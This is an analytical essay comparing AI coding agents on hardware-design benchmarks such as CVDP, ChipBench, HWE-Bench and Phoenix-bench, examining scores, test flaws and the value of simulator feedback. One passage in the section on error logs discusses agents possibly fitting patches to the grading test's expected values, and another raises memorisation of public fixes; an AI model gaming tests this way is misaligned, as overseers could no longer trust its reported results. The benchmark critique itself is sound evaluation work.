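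The ChipCraftX system scored 94.7% in April 2026 on a subset of 302 problems, with up to five rounds of error feedback per problem. The subset excludes all agent, comprehension, testbench and assertion problems. Grading the testbench and assertion problems requires a commercial simulator from Cadence, so researchers with only free tools tend to skip them.

Eryilmaz compares the 94.7% with a baseline of 33.56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet "on the same subset", but the 33.56% is an average over all eight code categories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 43% on the five categories in the subset, so the gap is about 52 points, not 61. Newer models, feedback and hints all contribute to it. Eryilmaz added hints while studying failures on CVDP itself, and some apply to specific circuits that the models kept getting wrong, such as a decoder for Sony remote controls. A company with a new design would have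 no such hints, so 94.7% probably overstates how well the system would do on that design.

### ChipBench: the same system solves a third

In ChipBench, by Yu and colleagues, AI models write 44 modules and repair 89 modules into which the researchers inserted bugs. Some repair tasks include a waveform. The AI models also write reference models of the same 44 modules in Python and the C++-based SystemC and CXXRTL, for a total of 132 reference-model tasks.

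The modules are harder than VerilogEval's. They are about four times as long and use about 14 times as many logic cells. Nine are parts of open-source processors, such as controllers and branch predictors, and these average 862 cells. Six contain other modules, and for these the prompt includes the inner modules' code and the model writes only the outer one. When the researchers asked the models to write the inner modules too, every model failed.

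Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.74%, level with the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The two decimal places suggest more precision than there is. The figure is a plain average of the success rates in three groups, two of which are tiny, so one more success among the six hierarchical modules would raise it by more than five points. Converting the percentages back into solved modules gives a clearer picture:

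| Group | Modules | Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt | MAGE with DeepSeek-V3 | ChipCraftX system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | 30 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Containing other modules | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Processor parts | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 15 | 17 | 15 |

(The published total is 44, but the percentages only work with 45, which is also how many Eryilmaz counts.)

The system that solved 94.7% of its CVDP problems did no better here than a single attempt by an older Claude model. Eryilmaz credits the three successes on the six hierarchical modules to splitting designs into pieces, and says that Claude Opus alone solved none of the six. But Yu and colleagues report that Claude Opus solved two.

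The system's score fell from 94.7% on CVDP to 33.3% on ChipBench. CVDP problems average 43 lines and ChipBench modules average 62, a difference too small to explain the drop. The intricacy of the processor parts probably explains some of it, but the system also solved only 11 of the 30 self-contained modules. So either its hints suited CVDP unusually well, or something in ChipBench's descriptions and tests causes reasonable answers to fail.

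Two other results suggest problems with the test. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 ten attempts per module did not help it solve any more processor parts. The rankings are also strange, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 12.6%, below the smaller Haiku 4.5 at 19.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is too capable for lack of skill to explain a 99% failure rate. Cut-off answers or code in an unexpected format seem more likely causes.

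### RTL-BenchLS: from modules to projects

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the problem of small samples in *RTL-BenchLS* by using more than 17,000 cases, and they test newer models. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on VerilogEval, close to the 81.7% that NVIDIA measured, but 54.1% on the 705 new module-writing problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.2% on those problems. Models do fairly well on designs under 100 lines, but their performance drops quickly beyond 200 lines.

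The new module problems use formal equivalence checking, which is stricter than simulation, so part of the drop from 82.1% to 54.1% may come from the grading. The rise from 54.1% to 74.2% between two versions of GPT-5 is easier to interpret because both faced the same test. It suggests that moderately realistic modules are not a lasting obstacle.

Agents have more trouble with whole projects, where they receive a specification for a complete design, such as a display controller or an encryption core, and have to write all the files. Wang and colleagues give partial credit for each testbench or formal check that the project passes, because many models complete almost no projects in full. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 20.8% of the credit in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, earned 21.7% in Claude Code. When only one module was missing from a project, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5%, about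 half its score on standalone modules.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned partial credit on the display controller. It wrote all 15 files, fixed a warning and ran its own simulations. Its design handled pixels, buffer switching and missing data correctly but failed the tests of its registers and display timing, so it scored three out of five. DeepSeek V3.2 also wrote all 15 files. A checker found two errors, and the agent fixed one before reaching its limit of 32 steps. The project didn't compile, so it scored zero. Wang and colleagues say their limits gave agents enough time, but a few more steps might have changed this result.

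More than half of the cases use a "round trip", in which a model reads a module and describes it, and then a fresh copy of the model rebuilds the module from the description alone. This removes the need for people to write specifications and tests whether the model can identify which details matter. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0% of these round trips. In one case, the original circuit computed a checksum by combining bits at positions 0, 5 and 12. GPT-4o's description mentioned only "certain bits", so the rebuilt circuit was wrong. Any model would have the same problem if an engineer left that detail out of a specification, so it makes sense to check the wording of a problem before blaming the model.

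### The shortage of Verilog to learn from

The count in HWE-Bench shows that models have far fewer Verilog files than Python files to learn from. The public files are also less useful than they could be, because data sets rarely link a design to its specification and tests (*Survey and Benchmarking of Large Language Models for RTL Code Generation*).

Extra training on Verilog nearly eliminates syntax errors but helps much less with the problems a model never solves, which suggests that a shortage of Verilog training data isn't the main problem. In NVIDIA's figures, 57.4% of answers from the general coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had syntax errors and 11.9% passed. For CodeV-R1-Qwen-7B, a Verilog specialist of the same size, 1.1% had syntax errors and 69.7% passed. The share of answers that failed on problems the model never solved fell only from 19.7% to 15.6%.

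Specialists also lose much of their advantage on harder tests. ScaleRTL, with 32 billion parameters, scored 75.0% on VerilogEval Human, close to GPT-5.2, but between 31% and 37% on the four CVDP categories, well below GPT-5. Training on more Verilog apparently teaches a model to write legal code and common small circuits. Designing less familiar circuits seems to depend more on general ability, which would explain why large general models overtook the specialists. That fits the optimistic view, although better data, with specifications and tests attached, might help more than the existing collections have.

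### Is the language itself the obstacle?

In another CVDP failure, a model assigned the results of operations on 4-bit inputs directly to an 8-bit output. The compiler accepts this, and AND still gives the correct result. But Verilog widens the input of NOT to eight bits before inverting it, so the inverse of 0000 comes out as 11111111 instead of 00001111.

*Arch* (Zhao, 2026) presents a hardware language designed for AI models to write. Its compiler translates Arch into SystemVerilog and rejects mismatched widths, accidental latches and signals that cross clock domains unsafely. Every block ends with its type and name, which makes nesting mistakes easy to detect. Zhao reports that designs in Arch passed 441 of 443 tests from VerilogEval and CVDP, and attributes the other two results to faults in VerilogEval.

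The experiment can't show that the language is the problem. Zhao worked on the language and the benchmark together. In early April 2026, 133 of 191 testable CVDP modules passed. Zhao then traced each failure to the compiler, the language, the design or the test setup, fixed it and tried again until everything passed. The final count excludes 15 of the 302 CVDP problems as unsuitable, mostly because they involve existing code. Zhao's description of the method doesn't name the model that wrote the designs, and there is no comparison with the same model writing Verilog under the same conditions.

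Arch would have caught the mismatched widths in the NOT example but not the late `done` signal, because a compiler has no information about when `done` should go high.

ChipBench is a better test because models wrote the same modules in both Verilog and Python, the language they know best. They usually did better in Python on the self-contained modules. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 43% in Python and 23% in Verilog. That advantage vanished on the harder modules. None of the 13 models solved any hierarchical module in Python on the first attempt, and only two solved any of the processor parts. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models know Python but lack the knowledge to model hardware. That is plausible, but the many zeros could also mean that the descriptions omit something or that the Python tests are too strict. Either way, Verilog's syntax is unlikely to be the main obstacle on difficult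 modules.

### Which view the results favour

Models from early 2026 correctly write most short modules with clear descriptions on the first attempt, and nearly all of them with feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show rapid progress on longer modules.

Models start to struggle when modules have to work together, which gives better support to the view that hardware is different. They did poorly at combining modules in CVDP and at writing projects in RTL-BenchLS. But writing an entire project is hard in software too, and neither benchmark includes a software task of equal size for comparison. ChipBench's low scores are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because its results are so erratic.

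Three experiments would help settle the question. The first is to give experienced engineers only the ChipBench prompts and see how many of their modules pass. If they also fail on the modules that no model can solve, the test is at fault. The second is to run one current model on all of CVDP, ChipBench and RTL-BenchLS, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback, and without hints developed on those problems. The third is to have the same model write matched projects in Python and Verilog, with specifications of similar length and equally thorough tests. A large gap between the two would be strong evidence that hardware requires something that software doesn't.

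## Fixing bugs in full hardware projects, compared with software projects

Repair tasks do not specify which module the agent should work on. HWE-Bench (April 2026) and Phoenix-bench (May 2026) use the same format as SWE-bench Verified, so software and hardware are easiest to compare on repair tasks.

### How HWE-Bench turns old bug fixes into tasks

Cui and colleagues began with more than 30,000 pull requests from six open-source hardware projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted and linked to a reported issue, then removed large rewrites, new features, and changes to documentation, build scripts and tools. After further checks, 417 bug fixes remained.

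Many hardware bugs have no automated test, so an AI agent wrote one for each fix, using the project's simulation setup where it could. Each test had to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' corrected version. Cui and colleagues also checked that a different correct fix would pass, and they reviewed the remaining tasks by hand.

*OriGent* (Cui, Zhou and Zhuo, 2026) describes thousands of training tasks that the same group at Peking University later built in much the same way. In one task, a USB circuit sends out a stored string and can start partway through it. With the string "HELLO, WORLD" and a start position of 2, the first character should be L, but the faulty circuit sends H. The main test starts the circuit at position 2 and checks for L. A second test starts it at position 0 and checks that H stays on the output until the receiver is ready, and that E comes next. The old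 code also passes this second test, which is meant to catch a patch that fixes the reported case but breaks the ordinary one.

For HWE-Bench, an automated review also checked that each rewritten bug report covered everything in the test without revealing the fix. The agents under evaluation had up to six hours and 500 steps per task and could build and simulate the project.

### The April scores

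| Project | Design | Tasks | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | Processor core | 35 | 97% | 86% | 80% |
| Caliptra | Security block | 16 | 94% | 88% | 63% |
| Ibex | Small processor core | 35 | 91% | 83% | 54% |
| XiangShan | High-performance processor | 54 | 69% | 67% | 41% |
| OpenTitan | Security chip | 245 | 64% | 64% | 43% |
| Rocket Chip | Processor chip generator | 32 | 63% | 59% | 44% |
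| All | | 417 | 70.7% | 68.1% | 47.7% |

OpenTitan supplies 59% of the tasks, so the overall score mostly reflects results on that project. If the six projects counted equally, GPT-5.4 would have scored about 80%.

GPT-5.4 did about equally well on OpenTitan, which has about 1.5 million lines of code, and Rocket Chip, which has 47,000, so larger projects are not always harder. Cui and colleagues attribute Rocket Chip's difficulty to the kinds of bugs it has. Over 40% of them involve configuration or the way modules fit together, compared with 20 to 25% elsewhere, and the symptoms of such bugs often appear in a different module from the fault. The language doesn't seem to matter much either. Rocket Chip and XiangShan both use Chisel, which generates Verilog from Scala code, but scores on XiangShan are close to those on OpenTitan.

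All seven models failed the same 45 tasks, and only GPT-5.4 solved another 22. Cui and colleagues say that the 45 typically combine intricate protocols with changes to several modules. Some may also have been unfair. *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task, Ibex-104, whose hidden test connects to three ports that don't exist in the old code. The port names appear only in the test and in the developers' fix, so an agent would have to guess them.

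### Why the models spread out

The same models score within 8 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, from 73% to 81%, according to their developers' documents. On HWE-Bench their scores spread over 23 points, and Cui and colleagues conclude that hardware tasks reveal differences between models that appear smaller on software tests.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the HWE-Bench paper cites no developer-reported score on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5.4 or GLM 5.1. OpenAI had stopped reporting such scores by then. Without those two models, scores on HWE-Bench span 20 points, from Kimi K2.5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

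A harder test also tends to spread scores further apart. On SWE-bench Verified, the weakest model failed about 1.4 times as often as the strongest. Among the five models with scores on both benchmarks, the ratio on HWE-Bench was about 1.6. By this measure, software and hardware differ much less than they do by score range, which is 8 points for software and 20 for hardware. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the models also score close together on SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark with many larger patches.

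Some of the differences come from how the agents worked. Kimi K2.5 tended to reread and edit the same file without considering the modules connected to it. GPT-5.4 searched widely before editing and averaged 78 tool calls per task, compared with Kimi's 28. But Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of only 20 calls, and it hardly ever compiled or simulated anything, so more activity doesn't necessarily lead to better repairs. Every developer had probably trained heavily on Python issues by 2026, which would bring scores on Python closer together and leave more room for differences on less familiar work.

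### Phoenix-bench and the fall from software

Zou and colleagues drew on many more projects for Phoenix-bench, which has 511 issues from 114 repositories. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 resolved 38.6% of them, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 resolved 38.0%.

Four other pairings of harness and model have public scores on both SWE-bench Verified and Phoenix-bench, and their scores are 37 to 58 percentage points lower on Phoenix-bench. The largest drop was for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines built to solve GitHub issues. It scored 72.8% on the Python issues in SWE-bench Verified and 14.5% on Phoenix-bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 in the same harness scored only 8.0% on Phoenix-bench. The smallest drop, 37 points, was for Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands, a more elaborate harness.

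Three of the four pairings use mini-SWE-agent, so the upper end of the range mostly reflects how poorly one simple harness transfers. GPT-5.2 resolved 33.9% of the Phoenix-bench issues in OpenHands. With that score, its drop from SWE-bench Verified is 39 points instead of 58, which is still large.

Hardware fixes are also larger and more spread out. The median patch in Phoenix-bench changes 63 lines in 7 places across 3 files, while the median patch in SWE-bench Verified changes 7 lines in one place. 14% of the Python fixes change more than one file, compared with 69% of the hardware fixes.

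### Why the two hardware benchmarks disagree

The 30-point gap between Claude Code's scores on the two benchmarks has several possible causes, because they differ in almost every part of their design:

| | HWE-Bench | Phoenix-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 6 established ones | 114 |
| Bug report | A new statement, checked against the test | The original issue text |
| Changes left out | New features, large rewrites | Few by size; some patches run to thousands of lines |
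| Tests | Written by an AI agent, mostly in the project's own simulation setup | A separate testbench and script for each issue, mainly using the free simulator Verilator |
| What the agent had | The problem statement, the project and its tools | The issue text and the repository |

Access to tools can't explain much of the difference for Claude Code. HWE-Bench agents could compile and simulate their patches, but the Claude models rarely did so.

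The bug reports probably matter more. In Phoenix-bench, 37 issues consist of only a short title. An independent judge examined a sample of 102 issues and found that 26.5% lacked key details. SWE-bench Verified has less of this problem because, according to the SWE-bench website, human reviewers checked that each description was clear and gave enough information to solve the task.

Some Phoenix-bench tasks also require a new feature instead of a repair. One comes from OH, a library of hardware components. Its test uses a module called `oh_tristate`, which doesn't exist in the old code, so the simulator stops with an error. An agent can pass only by creating a module with exactly that name and compatible ports. This is reasonable if the issue text gives those details, but otherwise close to impossible. Cui and colleagues excluded new features from HWE-Bench, so they avoided most tasks of this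 kind.

The changes also differ in size. Zou and colleagues class 305 of their 511 tasks as hard, meaning they involve at least four files or more than 50 changed lines. The median patch in this group has 205 changed lines, but the average is 3,349 because some patches include large amounts of generated code or code copied from other projects. An agent doesn't have to reproduce all of this code to pass, but such patches are often more like general updates than bug fixes.

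These choices are defensible, because real bug reports are often vague and engineers do have to add features. But engineers can ask the person who wrote the report what they meant, and the agents couldn't. HWE-Bench better measures whether an agent can find and fix a properly described fault, while Phoenix-bench is closer to what would happen if a company connected an agent to its issue tracker and let it work unattended.

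### How much of the fall is due to larger patches

Zou and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how many separate places the developers had changed in Verilog and SystemVerilog files:

| Developers' fix | Tasks | Claude Code | Codex | OpenHands with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One place in one file | 128 | 54% | 54% | 48% |
| Two to five places in one file | 91 | 45% | 40% | 37% |
| Six or more places, or several files | 292 | 30% | 30% | 27% |

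GPT-5.2 in OpenHands scores 39 points lower on Phoenix-bench than on SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes are small. The gap is 25 points when only the Phoenix-bench fixes that change one place are counted. As a rough estimate, larger patches therefore account for about 14 points, or a little over a third of the fall.

Vague reports could account for much of the rest of the gap. If 26.5% of these small fixes also lack key details and the agent fails all of them, its success rate on the others would be about 65%, only 8 points below the Python score. Agents surely solve some vague tasks, so the gap that vague reports don't explain is probably between 8 and 25 points. That gap also includes any advantage GPT-5.2 gets from having seen the Python fixes in training.

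These numbers are approximate. The two scores for GPT-5.2 come from different harnesses. The classification counts only Verilog and SystemVerilog files, so a fix in the easiest group may also include changes to other files.

Removing the effect of patch size also arguably removes part of what makes hardware hard. In one Phoenix-bench task, from a processor cache called HPDcache, the agent has to pass a new configuration signal to a module two levels down. It must add a port to each module on the way and connect them all, so one decision requires edits to three files. A Python programmer could often read the setting from a shared configuration object and change a single file. Hardware fixes are larger partly because modules exchange information only through explicit connections. An estimate that compares only small fixes therefore probably understates the difference between hardware and software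 work.

Software scores also fall when the tasks get harder. On Senior SWE-Bench, a more demanding software benchmark run by Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests for 62.1% of tasks in July 2026. Snorkel AI calls this a 40% improvement over Claude Opus 4.8, which implies a score of about 44% for the older model. The still earlier Opus 4.7 scored 38.6% on Phoenix-bench. The two benchmarks aren't matched, but hard software tasks can evidently also produce scores around 40%.

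OriGent comes closest to a matched comparison. Cui, Zhou and Zhuo ran one model, GLM-5.3, in one harness on their own hardware-related tasks and on samples from two collections of software tasks. The median hardware patch changed 132 lines, compared with 75 and 66 in the two software samples. When GLM-5.3 succeeded, it took a median of 113 turns on the hardware tasks, compared with 41 and 33 on the software tasks. That is roughly 60 to 70% more turns per changed line, so patch size alone doesn't explain the extra turns.

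GLM-5.3 didn't fail more often on hardware-related tasks than on software tasks. It solved 8,013 of the 8,861 hardware-related tasks that remained after cleaning, or about 90%, compared with 77% of the sampled tasks from one software collection and 55% from the other. Broken tasks in the software collections may explain some of this difference. More importantly, most of the "hardware" tasks in OriGent involve firmware or chip-design software, much of it in C and C++. The comparison therefore shows that projects around hardware take longer to work on, but it can't isolate the difficulty of Verilog.

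### Where repairs go wrong

Zou and colleagues divided Claude Code's 314 failures on Phoenix-bench by how far the agent got. In 94 cases, it changed no Verilog or SystemVerilog at all. In 148, it changed some but missed at least one of the files in the developers' fix. In the other 72, it reached every file but got the repair wrong. Missing a file isn't always a mistake, since a different fix might not need it, but agents usually seem to fail before they get to the details of the circuit.

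Claude Code failed on 63% of the bugs that affect control flow and state machines, the parts of a circuit that decide what happens next. This is close to its 61% failure rate across all tasks. Zou and colleagues also say that failures are concentrated in these bugs, which account for 152 of Claude Code's failures, but such bugs are very common in the benchmark. Testbench bugs were somewhat harder, with a failure rate of 74%.

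On HWE-Bench, Cui and colleagues found three types of failure by reading what the agents did.

#### Editing the file where the symptom shows

In one Ibex task, the processor gives the wrong information about an illegal instruction. The error shows up in the controller, which handles such instructions, and the agents kept editing the controller. But the fault was in the fetch stage, which reads instructions from memory and had passed on the wrong data.

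A less clear-cut Rocket Chip task involves a clock problem affecting the boot ROM, the memory that holds the first instructions a chip runs. Most agents changed only that module, while the developers reorganised the connections between five components. Du and colleagues describe what appears to be the same task, RocketChip-1493. Their agent had a waveform showing that the signal crossed between two clocks, but it still chose a small edit to one file. The waveform doesn't show that the developers preferred a redesign, and an experienced engineer who didn't know their plans might well have made the same choice.

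#### Breaking a handshake or state machine

Modules often pass data with a handshake. The sender raises a signal called `valid` when it has data to send, the receiver raises `ready` when it can accept the data, and the transfer happens at a clock edge where both are high. A repair can easily fix one half of this and forget the other. Suppose a report complains that bytes go missing when the receiver is busy, because the sender lowers `valid` after one cycle whether or not the receiver was ready. An agent might change the first of these lines and leave the second alone:

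```
if (valid && ready) valid <= 0;  // now waits for the receiver
data <= next_byte;               // still changes every cycle
```

The sender now waits, but the byte it is offering changes during the wait, so the receiver still gets the wrong byte. A test in which the receiver is always ready would not catch this bug.

In one real case, OpenTitan-22878, the agent had to correct a bundle of data for the key manager, the block that handles secret keys. It rebuilt the bundle in the file that the problem statement pointed to, but it kept the fields in their old order and didn't update the related signals that mark data as valid or invalid. Du and colleagues explain that the recorded values showed which fields were wrong, but not the order or the handshake that the protocol required.

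Agents also misunderstood a XiangShan task in which an instruction that reads from memory gets stuck. They found the comparison that was holding it up but tried to fix it using the wrong index. The developers instead based the comparison on the instruction's position in the reorder buffer, which tracks program order, and changed eleven files to make that position available. Cui and colleagues reported this mistake in April, and Du and colleagues described a similar one in October, in an agent that could query the waveform. In both studies, the agents found the right line but fixed it incorrectly because they didn't know the rule it was meant to enforce.

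#### Leaving related files unchanged

OpenTitan describes its registers in separate files, from which scripts generate other parts of the project. In one task, several agents correctly repaired the RTL of a register interface but didn't update the register description or the generated copies, so the test kept failing. Similarly, a testbench written for the old behaviour may reject a correct circuit. Software projects have similar dependencies, for example between a database and the code that uses it, but Cui and colleagues consider them less common in software repair benchmarks.

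GPT-5.4 may have done best partly because its patches accounted for these connections. Only 62% of the files it changed were also in the developers' fix, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. The extra files were mostly related templates, generated copies, tests and configuration. Changing them makes the patches take longer to review, but may still be safer in a project like OpenTitan.

### Scores from newer models

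Later models have done far better on HWE-Bench. Du and colleagues published runs with mid-2026 models in October, and OriGent includes the benchmark's November leaderboard. Du and colleagues couldn't run 29 of the OpenTitan tasks, so the fairest comparison over time uses the 172 tasks from the other five projects:

| Developer | April 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 74% | | Opus 5.5: 100% |
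| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 80% | | GPT-6.1 Sol: 95% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 59% | V4 Flash: 73% | V4.1 Flash: 90% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 54% | Kimi K2.6: 74% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 90% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1: 65% | | GLM-5.3: 87% |

(The October figures are for agents without the waveform tools that Du and colleagues developed, which raised the scores further.)

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.0% across all 417 tasks, and its four failures were all in OpenTitan. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 97.1%, and GLM-5.3 had the lowest score of the seven systems on the leaderboard, at 90.4%. The spread between systems has shrunk from 23 points in April to less than 9, so it probably arose because some developers were ahead of others, not because of a lasting feature of hardware. Cui and colleagues wrote in April that HWE-Bench posed a "lasting challenge" for agents, but agents had largely met it about seven months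 later.

Part of the improvement comes from changes to the test. The November scores are for version 1.1, which seems to have new problem statements for 50 tasks. Even if all 50 had been impossible before, the new wording could account for at most 12 of the 28 points by which the best score rose. Ibex-104 was probably among the tasks that changed, because Opus 5.5 solved all 35 Ibex tasks. If it wasn't, the model must have guessed the names of the missing ports or memorized them from the published fix.

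Memorization is a more serious concern, because all of the fixes are public and newer models have had more chances to see them in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. HWE-Bench scores alone can't show how much of the rise is due to memorization.

A training experiment in OriGent gives better evidence that the skill is real. Cui, Zhou and Zhuo started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model that scored 40.8% on HWE-Bench. Training it on successful repairs by DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash raised its score to 66.8%. They then had it attempt tasks itself, rewarding it only when its patch passed the tests, and it reached 74.2%. That is higher than GPT-5.4 scored in April, although on the revised version of the test. None of the training tasks came from the six HWE-Bench projects, so the model can't have learned the fixes during this training.

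At first, the model took an average of 25 turns per task and often stopped after one edit or a failed build. By the end, it took 222 turns, repeatedly compiling, simulating and reading logs until something worked. Some of this extra effort was wasted, since the failed attempts grew even longer than the successful ones.

More than two thirds of the tasks in the full OriGent collection concern firmware or chip-design software, and only a minority involve circuit descriptions. If the main obstacle were reasoning about parallel circuits, training on this mixture would be unlikely to overcome it. The result fits better with Zou and colleagues' explanation for the Phoenix-bench failures, that agents stop looking too early. They present this habit as a reason why hardware is a fundamentally different task, but a small model can largely unlearn it by practising on other projects, which better supports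 the optimistic view.

Even a model that solves nearly all of HWE-Bench may do worse on Phoenix-bench, where the bug reports are vaguer and the required changes are larger. Phoenix-bench's November revision gives no scores for GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

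## How much simulators and error logs help

If coding agents do worse on hardware mainly because they lack feedback, their scores should rise when they get it. Researchers have tested this in several ways since late 2025. The gains range from zero to 45 percentage points, depending largely on who wrote the tests and how much detail the logs contain.

### The loop

An agent with tools gets feedback from a compiler and a simulator after each edit. The compiler reports the file, the line and a description of any error, which is often enough for the agent to fix it. Once the code compiles, the agent runs a testbench in the simulator and uses the log to revise the code.

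The message counter in the section on single modules raised `done` one clock edge late. It compiles without errors, so the compiler is no help. A testbench that keeps running after an error would begin its log like this:

```
edge 4: done = 0, expected 1
edge 5: done = 1, expected 0
```

These two lines show that the signal arrives one edge late, and the agent can correct the condition that controls it. But the simulator can't determine when `done` should go high. The expected values come from the testbench, which somebody has to write first.

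### File names and error logs in Phoenix-bench

Zou and colleagues tested two kinds of help on Phoenix-bench. One was to give each agent a list of the files that the developers had changed. Claude Code's resolved rate rose only slightly, from 38.6% to 39.9%, and Codex and OpenHands gained almost the same amount.

The overall result changed little because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With the list, Claude Code solved 120 issues it had failed before, but it failed 113 of the 197 it had solved. Zou and colleagues conclude that agents treat the list as an instruction to edit and then break working code. They recommend more precise hints, since a list of files doesn't show which line to change or how a signal passes between modules.

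That may be right, but chance could explain much of the turnover. With the list, Claude Code solved 43% of the issues it had solved before and 38% of those it had failed, so its earlier success or failure on an issue hardly predicted the later result. Zou and colleagues didn't repeat their runs and acknowledge that they don't know how much results vary between runs, so two runs without any list might have differed almost as much.

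In the other experiment, the agents could read the log from Phoenix-bench's own tests after an attempt and make one correction:

| Agent | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 38.6% | 84.0% |
| Codex | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 75.9% |

With the log, Claude Code solved 78% of the failed issues where it had changed no hardware code, 74% of those where it had missed a file, and 69% of those where it had reached every file but made the wrong repair. The rate was lowest, at about 60%, for problems with tools and build environments, because the log can be empty or misleading in those cases.

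### What the log gives away

Part of the 45-point gain comes from having a second attempt. Claude Code's earlier successes still counted, so the correction could only raise the score. The file-list experiment gives a rough idea of how much a second attempt helps without a log. Claude Code solved 120 of its 314 failures in that experiment, which, added to the original 197 successes, gives 62%. By this estimate, the second attempt accounts for up to 23 points and the contents of the log for at least 22.

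The log also contains information that some bug reports leave out. In the task from the OH library, the log includes the name of the missing `oh_tristate` module, so the agent doesn't need to get it from the issue text. Many of the issues are vague, so the log probably helped partly by supplying details they lacked.

The same test also graded the final patch, so an agent could fit its patch to the expected values. Zou and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating in 749 successful patches and found no confirmed case. But 749 is also the number of issues the four commercial agents solved without the log, so the check probably didn't cover this experiment.

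An engineer is in a similar position when an automated test fails overnight. The test and its log already exist, and the engineer has to find the fault. An 84% score is impressive for that task. An engineer who gets a bug report from a user may have no failing test and must first work out from the report what the circuit should do. If the test is wrong, its log will misdirect the repair.

Research systems have often avoided this step. *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026) describes several that rely on trusted material, including VerilogCoder, which debugs with a supplied testbench, and COEVO, which compares its circuits' outputs with those of a reference design.

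The HWE-Bench grading tests are hidden, so the agent built by Du and colleagues makes its own test. It uses the bug report to identify the conditions for the bug, the event that triggers it and the behaviour that should follow. It then builds a simulation and accepts it only if the conditions and the trigger occur and the circuit misbehaves as described. After the repair, it replays the same simulation. All three models tested solved more tasks with this framework, but the framework also includes waveform tools and a search for related code, so the self-made test accounts for only part of the improvement.

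### Retrying without any feedback

Ardakani, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RTLuminate*, included the control that Phoenix-bench lacks. They ran two small Qwen2.5-Coder models on VerilogEval, with five candidate answers per problem and up to five rounds of revision. The table shows the share of problems with at least one passing answer:

| What the model received | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
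|---|---|---|
| No revisions | 12.2% | 25.6% |
| Only the fact that its answer was wrong | 16.7% | 39.1% |
| Compiler and simulator messages | 21.8% | 44.9% |
| A summary of the rules it broke | 28.2% | 51.9% |

The larger model gained 19 points over its first answers when it retried with simulator messages, and 13.5 points when it retried without them. Without the retry-only control, the full 19 points would have appeared to come from the simulator.

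The rules in the last row came from a program that looked for patterns in simulations of a correct design, such as "if `b` is 1, the output must be 1". The model then summarized the rules its code had broken as instructions for itself. These instructions worked better than simulator messages, but the rules alone worked slightly worse. Small models apparently have trouble interpreting raw logs. But an engineer designing a new circuit would have no correct version to derive the rules from.

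Knowing only whether the tests passed is of limited help in software too. In *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark for building backend services, agents could run the hidden tests but saw only whether they passed and, if not, the stage at which they failed. This feedback improved results, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still failed 49 of 56 tasks. It gave up on one after nine failed checks, although it had more checks left.

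### Why agents with tools did worse on some CVDP problems

*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, March 2026) is the first systematic study of agents on CVDP's agent problems. Its basic harness gives the model Linux commands, a compiler and a simulator. A second version adds a five-step prompt: read every file, write a plan, make only the planned changes, check them with the tools, and finish once the checks pass. A third version adds Verilator, used here to look for suspicious code, and the synthesis tool Yosys.

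| Model | No tools | Basic harness | Five-step prompt | Extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 42.4% | 47.6% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 42.0% | 45.7% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 43.5% | | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2% | 28.3% | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax | 23.9% | 23.6% | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.4% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 22.8% |

(Blank cells are combinations without a published score.)

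Yubeaton and colleagues conclude that a simple agent loop often lowers performance. Part of their evidence is that most models scored higher on CVDP's single-answer problems than on its agentic ones, but the two sets contain different problems. On the same problems, the loop clearly lowered scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi, raised them for Codex and Claude Opus, and made little difference for the others.

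Tools might lower a score for several reasons. In the harness, the model has to find the relevant files itself and use shell commands to save its answer in the right place, whereas without tools it gets all the relevant files in its prompt and only has to write an answer. The harness can also crash. In one run, Gemini wrote a reasonable circuit and simulated it, but the simulation printed so much output that the next prompt exceeded the model's limit of about a million tokens.

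Crashes ended 39% of Kimi's runs and 9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If none of those runs passed, Kimi passed about 36% of its remaining runs and Gemini about 47%, close to their scores without tools. These estimates are rough because the study reports some results inconsistently, such as a pass rate for GLM-4.7 of 28.3% in one place and 43.5% in another.

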